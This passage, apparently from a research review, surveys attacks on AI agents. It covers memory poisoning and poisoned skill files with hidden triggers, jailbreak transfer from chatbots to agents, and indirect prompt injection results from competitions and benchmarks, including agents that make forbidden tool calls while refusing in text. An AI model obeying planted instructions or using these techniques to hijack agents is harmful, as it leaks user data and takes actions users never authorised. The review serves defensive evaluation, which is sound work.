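The retrieval column covers all later tasks, including those in sequences where the agent never saved the instruction, so multiplying it by the next column gives the overall rate. For Letta, this is 72.2% × 64.1% = 46.3%.

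Graphiti always saved at least part of the instruction but rarely retrieved it, because its searches return short facts about how things are related. Letta always keeps part of its memory in the context. Its rates per task and per sequence are similar, which suggests that the attack usually affected either most of the later tasks in a sequence or none of them. With Memora, the attack affected more sequences but fewer tasks.

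In all five systems, the agent followed the refined instruction more often in later tasks than in the session where the instruction first appeared. For Letta, the rate rose from 25.8% to 46.3%. Part of the increase is explained by the search, which had selected wording for its later effect. The agent may also give more weight to a memory than to a tool result, particularly after it has followed the instruction once and saved a record of doing so. Yang and colleagues found such records, which are new copies of the instruction, in every system.

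Existing memories offer some protection. In another test, the agent started with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation in memory and then worked across all four environments. It followed the instruction in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. Tests that start with an empty memory may therefore overstate the risk to long-standing users. Even so, at least one attack succeeded in 45.2% of the sequences with Memora.

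### True experiences that teach the wrong lesson

A record can be correct and still mislead an agent that draws general rules from its experiences. Suppose 130 people need buses that seat 40 each. Dividing gives 3.25, so the agent correctly rounds up to four buses. If it concludes that it should always round up, it will get many other calculations wrong.

In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) turned this weakness into an attack. The attacker submits unusual problems with correct solutions and warns of disaster if anyone uses a different method. In the bus example, the warning might describe passengers stranded in a storm. When the agent later reviews its recent tasks, it turns the unusual method into a rule that it applies to ordinary problems.

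This lowered a GPT-4o agent's accuracy from 91.4% to 40.3% on school mathematics and from 87.1% to 42.9% on medical questions. On tool-use tasks, accuracy fell less, from 98.3% to 86.8%, but the agent took an average of 2.87 steps instead of 1.18, which would make it more expensive to run.

The correct examples did little damage by themselves. On the mathematics problems, the attack succeeded in 8.9% of cases when the attacker submitted only the problems, 14.6% when the solutions were added, and 59.1% when the warnings were added too. The attack was also weak unless malicious cases made up most of the tasks the agent reviewed together. An attacker might manage this on a system with few users, but would be unlikely to on one where hundreds of others add tasks.

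Wang and colleagues also compared several memory attacks on the same mathematics problems. In one condition, another language model checked inputs and memories for errors and harmful content.

| Attack | Entered memory | Success without the check | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 74.3% | 68.9% | 14.9% |
| AgentPoison | 100% | 46.3% | 5.7% |
| MemoryGraft | 100% | 52.6% | 5.4% |
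| OEP | 77.4% | 59.1% | 40.3% |

OEP was by far the strongest attack when the check was used, because each solution was correct where the agent recorded it, but another attack was stronger without the check. The researchers adapted the competing attacks to this setting themselves, so those attacks might do better with more tuning.

In *MemForm*, Pan, Shao and colleagues (2026) separated the ways a memory can go wrong as an agent forms it. They built pairs of cases matched as closely as possible except for one change, then compared the agent's later decisions. The table gives the multiple-choice results for the most and least resistant of six models.

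| What changed | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Text written directly to memory | 20.4% | 90.6% |
| Some true records replaced with false ones | 19.1% | 78.5% |
| Context showing where a true lesson applies | 46.9% | 71.3% |
| Which true records the agent kept | 52.4% | 84.3% |
| Order in which the agent processed true records | 37.1% | 95.1% |

Averaged over the five changes, the six models' success rates ranged from 35.2% to 84.0%. They were higher, at 49.0–87.1%, when the agents answered in their own words. True records misled Claude Sonnet 5 more often than false ones did. In a further test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash decided correctly 96.2% of the time when its memory drew on all the available records, but only 28.8% when it drew on the misleading selection.

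Pan and colleagues made these changes directly, but an outsider could rarely control which records an agent keeps or the order in which it reads them. They also counted only questions the model had answered correctly both without a memory and with a clean one. The rates therefore measure how easily a distorted memory misleads a model, not how easily an attacker could distort the memory.

Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, attacked a defence that writes new rules after it detects an attack. An injected instruction made the agent add a stranger to a private Slack channel. The defence correctly flagged this as harmful, but then wrote a rule that also blocked legitimate invitations. Over ten runs of five legitimate membership tasks, the agent's successes fell from 50 out of 50 to 18. The defence still blocked the original injection every time.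 The attack works only if the agent obeys that injection, and three newer models that Noor and Jiang tried did not.

Skill files can also be poisoned. Noor and Jiang describe two attacks. SkillPoison removes the conditions from successful experiences so that an agent writes a skill that applies too widely. TBA uses ordinary requests to build a hidden trigger into a skill without affecting its normal performance.

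### Imitation, instruction or false fact?

Researchers call all of these attacks memory poisoning, but the agent can go wrong by copying an example, obeying a stored instruction or believing a false fact. AgentPoison is closest to the demonstration attacks on standalone language models, because the agent retrieves complete worked examples. In MINJA, the agent copies reasoning that begins with a false claim about where data is stored. MemoryGraft's "successes" are largely advice in the form of questions and answers. The false memories in Pulipaka and colleagues' study and the instructions in MemoryDojo aren't examples. In OEP, the agent starts from examples but ends up following a rule it wrote itself.

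MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases, allows a rough comparison. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) used it to test two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They planted material in files, emails, web pages and tool results, checked what each agent saved, and then made a related request in a new session. The columns for both stages give the share of planted material that was saved, multiplied by the share of saved material that was then used.

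| What the attacker plants | Hermes: written | Hermes: used once written | Hermes: both stages | OpenClaw: both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% | 8.1% |
| Command that waits for the user to say something like "yes" | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% | 9.4% |
| Claim repeated until the agent's summary includes it | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% | 5.1% |
| False fact | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% | 0.5% |
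| False record of a past success | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% | 3.7% |
| Task that becomes a harmful skill | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% | Not applicable |

Hermes saved false records of success more readily than plain commands to remember something, but it acted on them less than half as often. This suggests that imitation is a weaker influence than instruction, at least for this model. The evidence from OpenClaw is less clear, because saved false records influenced it 11.7% of the time, close to the 13.8% for commands that waited for the user's reply.

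Much of the difference between the agents comes from their design. Hermes places its saved memory in the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model runs a search. Hermes also saves material more freely.

The planted items differed in content as well as form, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of imitation. A cleaner experiment would store the same harmful step as a command, a fact and a worked example, then make the same later request each time. Skills would still be hard to classify, because an agent derives them from an example but later follows them as instructions. Hermes also revises its skills after using them. Dash and colleagues warn that it treats any step that ran without an error as proven, so later versions of a skill can build on the harmful step.

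## What carries over from chat models to agents, and between models

Greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), many-shot jailbreaking and advICL began as attacks on standalone language models. Whether such attacks carry over to agents involves three questions, each of which needs a different experiment.

| Question | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Does an attack type work on agents? | Model, harmful goal and general method | Chatbot or agent, with new attack text for each |
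| Does an attack string still work inside an agent? | Model, harmful goal and exact string | Chatbot or agent |
| Does an attack made for one model work on another? | Agent software, task and exact string | Model |

All three experiments also need a baseline without the attack. If an agent already carries out a harmful request when asked plainly, its compliance after a jailbreak string is added isn't evidence that the string worked.

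Researchers have mostly answered the first two questions by testing jailbreaks, where the user makes the harmful request. Indirect prompt injection is harder to compare between chatbots and agents because a plain chatbot doesn't read web pages or tool results.

### The same model as chatbot and as agent

*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) tests chatbots and browser agents on two versions of the same 100 harmful requests. The chat version might ask for an email that persuades someone to reveal their social security number, while the browser version asks the agent to write that email to a particular address. For 77 of the requests, the agents worked on imitation websites. GPT-4o judged whether each chatbot or agent attempted the harmful task, but it sometimes missed attempts and sometimes counted responses that weren't attempts.

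When asked plainly, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. The gap was much smaller for some models. Agents built on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted only 11% and 10%.

Kumar and colleagues then tried attacks developed for chatbots on the requests each agent had refused. These included a fixed GCG suffix optimised on smaller models and a fixed suffix that other researchers had found by random search against GPT-4. They also rewrote the requests by hand. The table gives the share of refused requests that agents attempted under each attack, calculated from the published totals.

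| Model behind the agent | Requests refused | GCG suffix | Random-search suffix | Human rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 58% | 31% | 92% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 33 | 55% | 21% | 97% |
| o1-preview | 87 | 8% | 9% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 | 90 | 8% | 14% | 70% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 89 | 3% | 1% | 33% |

The method of human rewriting carried over to every agent. The fixed strings worked fairly often on the two GPT-4 agents and rarely on the others. These results cover only agents, so they don't show whether the strings were less effective in a browser than in a chat.

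*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of having tools from the effect of a jailbreak. It tested five open models on 384 harmful requests, each presented as a plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus jailbreak-style pressure. It then counted how many of the requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the other versions.

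| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools | Unsafe call with tools and jailbreak framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 65.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 10.7% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

The tools had a larger effect than the jailbreak framing, which didn't help the attacker on three of the five models. But the versions with tools also named the tools to use, so the change in wording may explain some of the gap. Chance may explain some of it too, since a model that refuses a request once might comply if someone repeats it in the same chat. Command R's rates were low mainly because it seldom used tools. It called one for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

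A possible cause is that safety training mostly rewards refusing in words. In each model, Gupta and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal. When a run with an unsafe call is compared with a run without one, both chosen at random, the pattern is weaker in the unsafe run 76–86% of the time, depending on the model. When they restored the pattern to its strength in the chat version, 13–90% of the unsafe calls disappeared. In most of these cases the model stopped calling tools, so the weaker pattern is only part of the explanation.

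A model can refuse and comply in the same run. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that all six leading models they tested sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then refused in their final message. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the model to check that each action was authorised. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), 33.6% of open models' harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. Evaluators who read only the messages would have counted those runs as safe.

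The two kinds of refusal are partly connected, though. *Before Retrieval Begins* also reports that training on just 80 written refusals, mixed with harmless examples, sometimes reduced harmful tool calls. On one small Llama model, the same training made the agent use its tools less for legitimate requests.

Methods that search for attack text also carry over to agents, but they work better when adapted for them. *From Expected Harmfulness to Likelihood* (2026) ran GCG on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, with Llama-3.1-8B as the model. GCG succeeded in 37.5% of cases. UDora, which includes the agent's reasoning in its search, reached about 62%, and the paper's own agent method reached 75%.

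### What helps and hinders the attacker

In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a web agent from GPT-4o one component at a time. They made each of ten harmful requests three times and counted how often the model clearly refused.

| Set-up | Clear refusals |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | 100% |
| User's goal also placed in the system prompt | 93.3% |
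| Actions also chosen one at a time | 73.3% |
| Past actions and page contents also included | 53.3% |

Each set-up had only 30 runs, and the first drop amounts to two of them, so the order of the components' importance is uncertain. Choosing actions one at a time made no difference unless the goal was also in the system prompt. When the model planned all its actions in advance, it refused 83.3% of the time instead of 73.3%, perhaps because the whole plan looks more harmful than any single click.

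A longer input alone doesn't explain much. Kumar and colleagues added about 25,000 tokens of a Wikipedia page's code before their chat requests, and only Gemini 1.5 became more likely to comply.

An attacker can also use an agent's repeated steps to split a harmful goal into calls that look ordinary. *AgentLAB* (2026) tested attacks that span many turns and reported an average success rate above roughly 70% against GPT-5.1. The model often resisted direct persuasion but failed to recognize the same goal when the attacker split it up.

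An agent also gives an attacker more places to put text. In *LITMUS* (2026), a benchmark that runs agents on a real operating system, attacks that delivered instructions indirectly, such as through skill files, worked best on both DeepSeek-v3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Jailbreak rhetoric borrowed from chat moderately raised DeepSeek's compliance but not Claude's. An agent's ability to act also helps the attacker, because a bank transfer takes effect as soon as the agent makes it, whereas a person can ignore a harmful paragraph from a chat model.

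More steps can also work against the attacker. If an agent has a 10% chance of making a harmful mistake at each of five steps, and one mistake is enough, the attack succeeds 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). But an attack that needs five actions in a row, each with a 90% chance of success, succeeds only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the agent could still notice the problem at a later step and undo the damage. For example, an agent that puts the wrong T-shirt in the cart may see the price at checkout and remove it.

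An agent that doesn't refuse a harmful task can still fail to complete it because real websites are difficult to use. When Chiang and colleagues moved their agent from imitation sites to real ones, clear refusals fell from 53.3% to 10%, but completed harmful tasks also fell, from 33.3% to 3.3%.

Unlike a chatbot user who types a jailbreak, an outsider attacking an agent doesn't know the user's request and must also get the injected text through the agent's software intact. Knowing the request can help. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, injections that mentioned the user's task succeeded up to nearly six times as often as generic ones.

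### A competition with 271,588 attempts

The most detailed public data on transfer between models come from the competition that the security company Gray Swan AI hosted and NIST helped to analyse. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and that 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

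The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that used tools such as email, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents that operated a computer from screenshots. In one scenario, the user asks whether any emails are urgent. The participant controls a marketing email and tries to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the agent's reply.

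The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still hijacked Opus at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Agents that used tools were the easiest to hijack (4.8%), followed by computer-use agents (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%).

These rates don't predict how often attacks succeed outside the competition. Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which action to aim for. But they had only one turn to influence the agent, and many were beginners. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity.

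Dziemian and colleagues identified 27 strategies in the attack attempts, which used about four each. Forged reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, ahead of telling the agent not to think about safety (4.1%) and promising rewards or threatening punishment (4.0%). Emotional appeals had the lowest, at 1.6%. Most strategies fell between 3% and 4%, so the choice of strategy mattered less than the choice of model. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks, which presented the task as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

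More capable models weren't reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and its attack success rate was weak (r = −0.31, p = 0.3), accounting for about 10% of the variation. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.3, so a substantial link remains possible. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%, respectively. The developer seemed to matter more, since the Claude and GPT-5 models all had low rates.

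### Which attacks work on other models

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. They ran each attack once on every model that could handle its scenario, including two that weren't in the competition. The table shows part of the resulting matrix.

| Model the attacks had beaten | Attacks | Success on other models |
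|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% on Claude Opus 4.5, above 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The figures for Opus attacks are imprecise because there were only 44 attacks. A measured rate of 44% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 59%. Attacks didn't always work again on the model they had originally succeeded against, though at least half did for the Claude and GPT models.

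Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weaker models rely on simpler tricks. But much of the asymmetry in transfer would appear even if the attacks didn't differ in this way. Of the 2,679 attacks, 2.5% (about 67) worked on Opus and 53% (about 1,420) worked on Qwen. Even if all 67 also worked on Qwen, less than 5% of the attacks that worked on Qwen would also work on Opus.

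Selection can explain why the observed rate was lower still. Someone who beats Qwen with a crude injection has no reason to improve it, so many of the attacks collected for Qwen were only just strong enough to beat it. In a simplified example, every attack has a strength from 0 to 100 and beats any model with a lower resistance. If Opus has a resistance of 95 and Qwen 50, every attack that beats Opus also beats Qwen, but an attack with a strength of 60 beats only Qwen. The stronger attacks could exploit the same kind of weakness as the weaker ones.

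The scenarios may also have differed in difficulty. Participants succeeded against Opus in only about a third of the main scenarios, but Qwen's 276 attacks must come from at least 31 scenarios, because each scenario was limited to nine attacks. Many of these attacks therefore had goals that nobody had achieved against Opus. Comparing the two models' attacks within the same scenarios would remove this difference.

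Participants could also have reused attacks. If someone refined an injection on models that were easier to attack until it worked on Opus, it would work on the easier models too. The organisers hid the models' names, but people could still try the same text on all of them. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that such reuse may have inflated the transfer rates. They found five families of near-identical attacks, and in four of these, a single person had written every attack.

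But reuse can't be the whole explanation, because the same asymmetry appears in tests with no human participants. *It's a TRAP!* tested the same 630 combinations of task and injection on six models. Of the combinations that worked on GPT-5, 90% also worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although only 20% of all combinations did. If the two models' weaknesses were unrelated, the first figure would also be about 20%. Combinations that worked on the much weaker DeepSeek-R1 transferred to the other models only 39.1% of the time on average. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) used an automated search to generate attacks. Those made for a 70-billion-parameter model worked on an 8-billion-parameter model 92% of the time within four attempts, but attacks made for other models worked much less well on a 120-billion-parameter model.

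So models share weaknesses, at least in the sense that attacks and situations that are hard for one model to resist tend to be hard for others. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, offer evidence that transfer depends on similarity between models as well as attack strength. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts, and jailbreaks made for the imitator then worked better on the model it imitated. The training included no attacks, which suggests that similar internal representations make transfer easier. The competition data can't show that the attacks on Opus exploit a deeper flaw than the other attacks do.

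An attack that works on a resistant model can fail on a more vulnerable one, because the target must be able to follow the attack as well as not refuse it. *The Trojan Example* (2025) reports that jailbreaks made for stronger models succeeded only about 17% of the time on Llama3-8B, which tried to comply but couldn't decode the disguised request. Simpler jailbreaks made for Llama3-8B worked 93% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

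Strings found with gradients transfer especially badly. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) reports that the success rate of GCG injections fell from 58.6% to 5.6% when they were transferred to Llama 3.1, while the rate for its own, more natural text fell from 71.6% to 44.4%. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, injections optimised on small open models worked on new tasks but not on GPT-5. An attacker can avoid this problem by reusing the model that writes the attacks rather than the attacks. The small attacker model that Yin and colleagues trained on other targets also wrote effective injections for GPT-6-Luna.

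### Little evidence on adversarial demonstrations

Hardly any studies have tested whether adversarial demonstrations that work on plain models also work on agents. Mo and colleagues described such attacks on agents but didn't test them, and the tests of transferable advICL covered only a plain model that classified short texts.

Some agent studies test attacks similar to adversarial demonstrations. One of the five manipulation methods in *It's a TRAP!* uses repeated patterns like those in many-shot jailbreaking, but places them in a web page instead of the agent's own examples. In the competition, attacks containing forged messages from the user and the assistant succeeded in 3.7% of attempts, and about 30% of those worked when the researchers reran them across the models. Such messages can give an agent false permission as well as an example to imitate, so the result doesn't isolate the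 effect of the example.

Poisoned skill files transferred better between agent models, succeeding in 79–97% of cases in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026). However, the agents were following written procedures, which are closer to instructions than to demonstrations. A direct test of chat-to-agent transfer would place the same altered examples in a chatbot's prompt and an agent's prompt, keep the model and the later request the same, and compare the chatbot's answers with the agent's actions. Repeating the test with a second model would measure transfer between models.

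## How often the attacks succeed against current agents

Published attack success rates for a single model can range from zero to over 90%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna is a good example because researchers have tested several of the attacks described earlier on it. The table also includes a result from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which compares models on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan.

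| Attack on GPT-5.6-Luna | What the rate counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker trained only against Luna | Attempts during training | 0% |
| Instruction split into fragments | Cases in which a search of up to 129 runs found a working version | 9% |
| Gray Swan's collected attacks | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | 43.9% |
| Attacker trained on an easier model first | Single attempts | 69.6% |
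| Same attacker with ten attempts | Cases with at least one success | 93.8% |

These tests differ in how many attempts the attacker gets and how well the attack suits the model. Other tests also differ in whether the developer's safeguards are on, what kind of agent the model controls, and what counts as a success.

### One attempt and two hundred

In February 2026, Anthropic published results of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer through its graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

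Some scenarios must be far harder to attack than others, because attacks still failed in more than a fifth of the scenarios after 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would succeed at least once within 15 attempts about 95% of the time (1 − 0.822¹⁵), and the chance of failing 200 times in a row would be about 1 in 10¹⁷.

The 78.6% figure matches 11 broken scenarios out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests of this kind use 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each. If the February test was the same size, the attacker failed every attempt on three scenarios and succeeded in about 23% of attempts on the other 11. When all 200 attempts on a scenario fail, the true success rate is probably below 1.5% per attempt.

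More generally, if each attempt on scenario i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the expected share of n scenarios broken within k attempts is

(1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

When success rates differ between scenarios, this is always lower than what you get by putting the average success rate into the formula for independent attempts. An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than either calculated rate.

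The July results for Opus 5 are more extreme. The attacker succeeded in 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) across the 14 scenarios. All 15 successes came from the 200 attempts on one scenario, a rate of 7.5%. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the attacker would have broken about nine of them. For someone whose agent does work like that in the vulnerable scenario, 7.5% is a better guide to the risk than the average.

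When an attack is repeated, its success rate can rise at first almost as fast as if the attempts were independent, then level off. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for an earlier model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate would be 38% after ten and 99% after 100. By then, the attacker has probably succeeded on most of the easy cases, so further attempts go mainly to the hard ones.

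### Replaying attacks from competitions

Gray Swan builds its benchmark from injections that people submit to its public competitions. It removes duplicates, keeps attacks that worked on several models, and replays them against newer ones. The agents write code, use tools such as email, or operate a computer from screenshots. Attackers try to make them take harmful actions that can't be undone, such as leaking private data, deleting files or transferring money.

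Anthropic published one set of scores in July 2026. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a more capable model, reported scores on an enlarged version of the test. The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts succeeds.

| Model | July version | September version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not tested | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 20.0% | Not given |
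| Best model from another developer | 16.5% (Muse Spark) | 9.2% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |

Opus 5's rate more than doubled between the two versions, which Anthropic published less than six weeks apart. The benchmark had grown from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The September tests also included fallback, a feature of Anthropic's products that has an older model answer when a classifier detects a possible cyberattack or biological weapons request. Fallback didn't make Fable 5.1 or its predecessor easier to hijack on this benchmark, so the new attacks are the more likely reason for Opus 5's higher rate.

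In the published totals, five of Fable 5.1's 7,124 runs ended in a hijacking. With so few successes, the true rate on these attacks could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16% per attempt, which is still lower than Opus 5's 0.4%.

Anthropic ran its models without protections specific to injection. It tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include such protections, so this difference doesn't favour Claude. The choice of attacks can still distort a comparison. Participants in the competitions tailored their attacks to the models they were targeting, so those models usually do worse on the benchmark. Anthropic therefore left them out of the September results.

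### Attackers that learn from the test

A replayed attack can't adapt when a model resists it, so for a harder test Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. In the coding tests, Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models in 40 scenarios, then runs it on the newest models in the same scenarios without training it against them first.

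The next table gives the September results by type of agent, with the models reasoning before they act. Each cell shows the success rate per attempt, followed by the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The coding and desktop tests allowed 200 attempts per scenario, and the browser test allowed ten. The browser test used attacks that professional testers had developed on Claude Opus 4.7.

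| Type of agent | Fable 5.1, no injection safeguards | Fable 5.1, with safeguards | Opus 5, no injection safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original attacker | 9.26% (31/40) | 2.05% (18/40) | 2.68% (27/40) | 0.39% (11/40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% (38/40) | 12.80% (36/40) | 90.93% (40/40) | 18.21% (40/40) |
| Desktop | 0.07% (2/14) | 0.07% (2/14) | 0.18% (1/14) | 0.18% (1/14) |
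| Browser | 2.64% (10/110) | 0% (0/110) | 2.09% (7/110) | 0% (0/110) |

The stronger coding attacker, which had trained for longer and on more varied attacks, raised the success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93% in the same 40 scenarios. Safeguards cut this rate by four-fifths, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario. Anthropic considers the test far easier for the attacker than real conditions, because outsiders don't know their target's exact tasks, and they risk detection with each attempt.

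Fallback, which passes some requests to another model to guard against a different kind of misuse, explains some of the coding results. With the original attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the valid requests sent to Fable 5.1 and 57% of those sent to Opus 5. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 without fallback in July, the same attacker had succeeded in only 0.56% of attempts. Fallback had apparently made the product more vulnerable because Opus 4.8 was easier to hijack.

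In the stronger coding test, none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking, and every successful attack came through the older model. This is encouraging, but the classifier had already diverted about 64% of the requests, which may have included the most dangerous attacks. In the browser test, fallback to the older model occurred in about 16% of attempts and accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded in roughly 12% of attempts with fallback and 0.9% of those without.

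Even the ranking of agent types by vulnerability depends on the attacker. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Fable 5.1 was more vulnerable when it operated a computer from screenshots (4.1% within 15 attempts) than when it wrote code (0.3%) or used tools (0.0%). With Shade, coding agents were more vulnerable than desktop agents. A coding agent's low score on one set of attacks therefore doesn't show that coding agents in general are hard to attack.

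Claude Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better as a coding agent than the more capable Opus 5. When neither model had injection safeguards, the stronger attacker succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against Sonnet 5, about a fifth of its rate against Opus 5. Switching off Sonnet 5's reasoning roughly doubled the attacker's success rate against it, to 40.30%. Sonnet 5 was also the hardest Claude model to hijack in the browser, where attacks had a 0.28% success rate.

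Attack success rates have fallen on some tests. On desktop tests, the rate was 17.8% for Opus 4.6, compared with 7.14% for Opus 4.8 and 0.54% for Opus 5 in July. The attacks may have changed after the Opus 4.6 test, but Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 side by side. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which it announced in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

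### An independent test of terminal agents

University researchers have reported much higher success rates than most of Anthropic's. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models as terminal agents, which work by typing commands, on 40 tasks such as fixing bugs, organising files and deploying software. They planted 56 kinds of attack in file names, file contents, settings, archives and the output of commands. In one example, they put an instruction to upload the user's private login key in a program's comment.

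Each agent could run one command at a time in an isolated container and had no separate tools for email or editing. Across 26,220 runs without defences, the attacks had an average success rate of 19.6%, and the rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%.

The researchers scored each run in two ways. GPT-4o-mini read the record and judged whether the injection had influenced the agent's actions or decisions, and a program checked for concrete evidence, such as a changed password file or a request to the attacker's server. The table gives the attack success rate under each method for five of the models, along with GPT-4o-mini's estimate of how often the agent completed the user's task under attack.

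| Model | Attack success, judge | Attack success, program | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% | 42.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.4% | 8.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41.9% | 36.2% | 69.3% |

The lowest rate, Sonnet 4.6's 3.2%, is misleading because the model often reached the spending limit Nguyen and colleagues had set for each run before it finished. They warn against treating the rate as a sign of robustness, and the program found evidence of a successful attack more than three times as often.

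The average may also be too low, because GPT-4o-mini tended to miss attacks that human reviewers counted as successful. It agreed with the reviewers only moderately (κ = 0.53, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A committee of three models agreed with them much better (κ = 0.92).

GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a normal part of the task and carried them out alongside the requested work. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user who checked only the finished work would usually have found nothing missing.

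### Why the two sets of results differ

The INFUSE rates are per attempt, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the gap. On Gray Swan's July benchmark, Opus 5's rate per attempt was 0.2%, about a hundredth of the INFUSE average. Gray Swan had also selected attacks that worked on several models, so they should be stronger than a typical INFUSE attack.

A more likely explanation is the choice of models. The newest models in INFUSE were GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, and it didn't include Opus 5, Fable 5.1 or any version of GPT-5.6. The seven newest commercial models in the test still average 17.3%, only slightly below the figure for all 19, so old models alone don't explain the high average. But several of these seven are small, inexpensive versions, and the averages are weak evidence of how the best models now available would do.

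The success rate also depends on the agent's software. Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful combinations of task and attack in Claude Code or Codex CLI, two commercial coding agents, without changing the model. Only 102 (22.4%) succeeded again. Some of the others would probably have failed on a second run in the original agent too, so the new software may not explain the whole drop. Still, a success rate measured on a bare terminal agent is a poor estimate of the rate for a finished product.

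Evaluators also set different thresholds for success. An INFUSE attack could count if it influenced the agent's decisions, whereas Gray Swan's attacker had to get the agent to take a specific harmful action. If an agent starts to follow an injection and then stops, the attack could therefore count as a success in one test and a failure in the other.

Models from early 2026 have similar rates on another benchmark. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard from May, lists 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results make it less likely that the INFUSE rates are a quirk of one test, but they don't cover the newest models either.

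### From test results to real attacks

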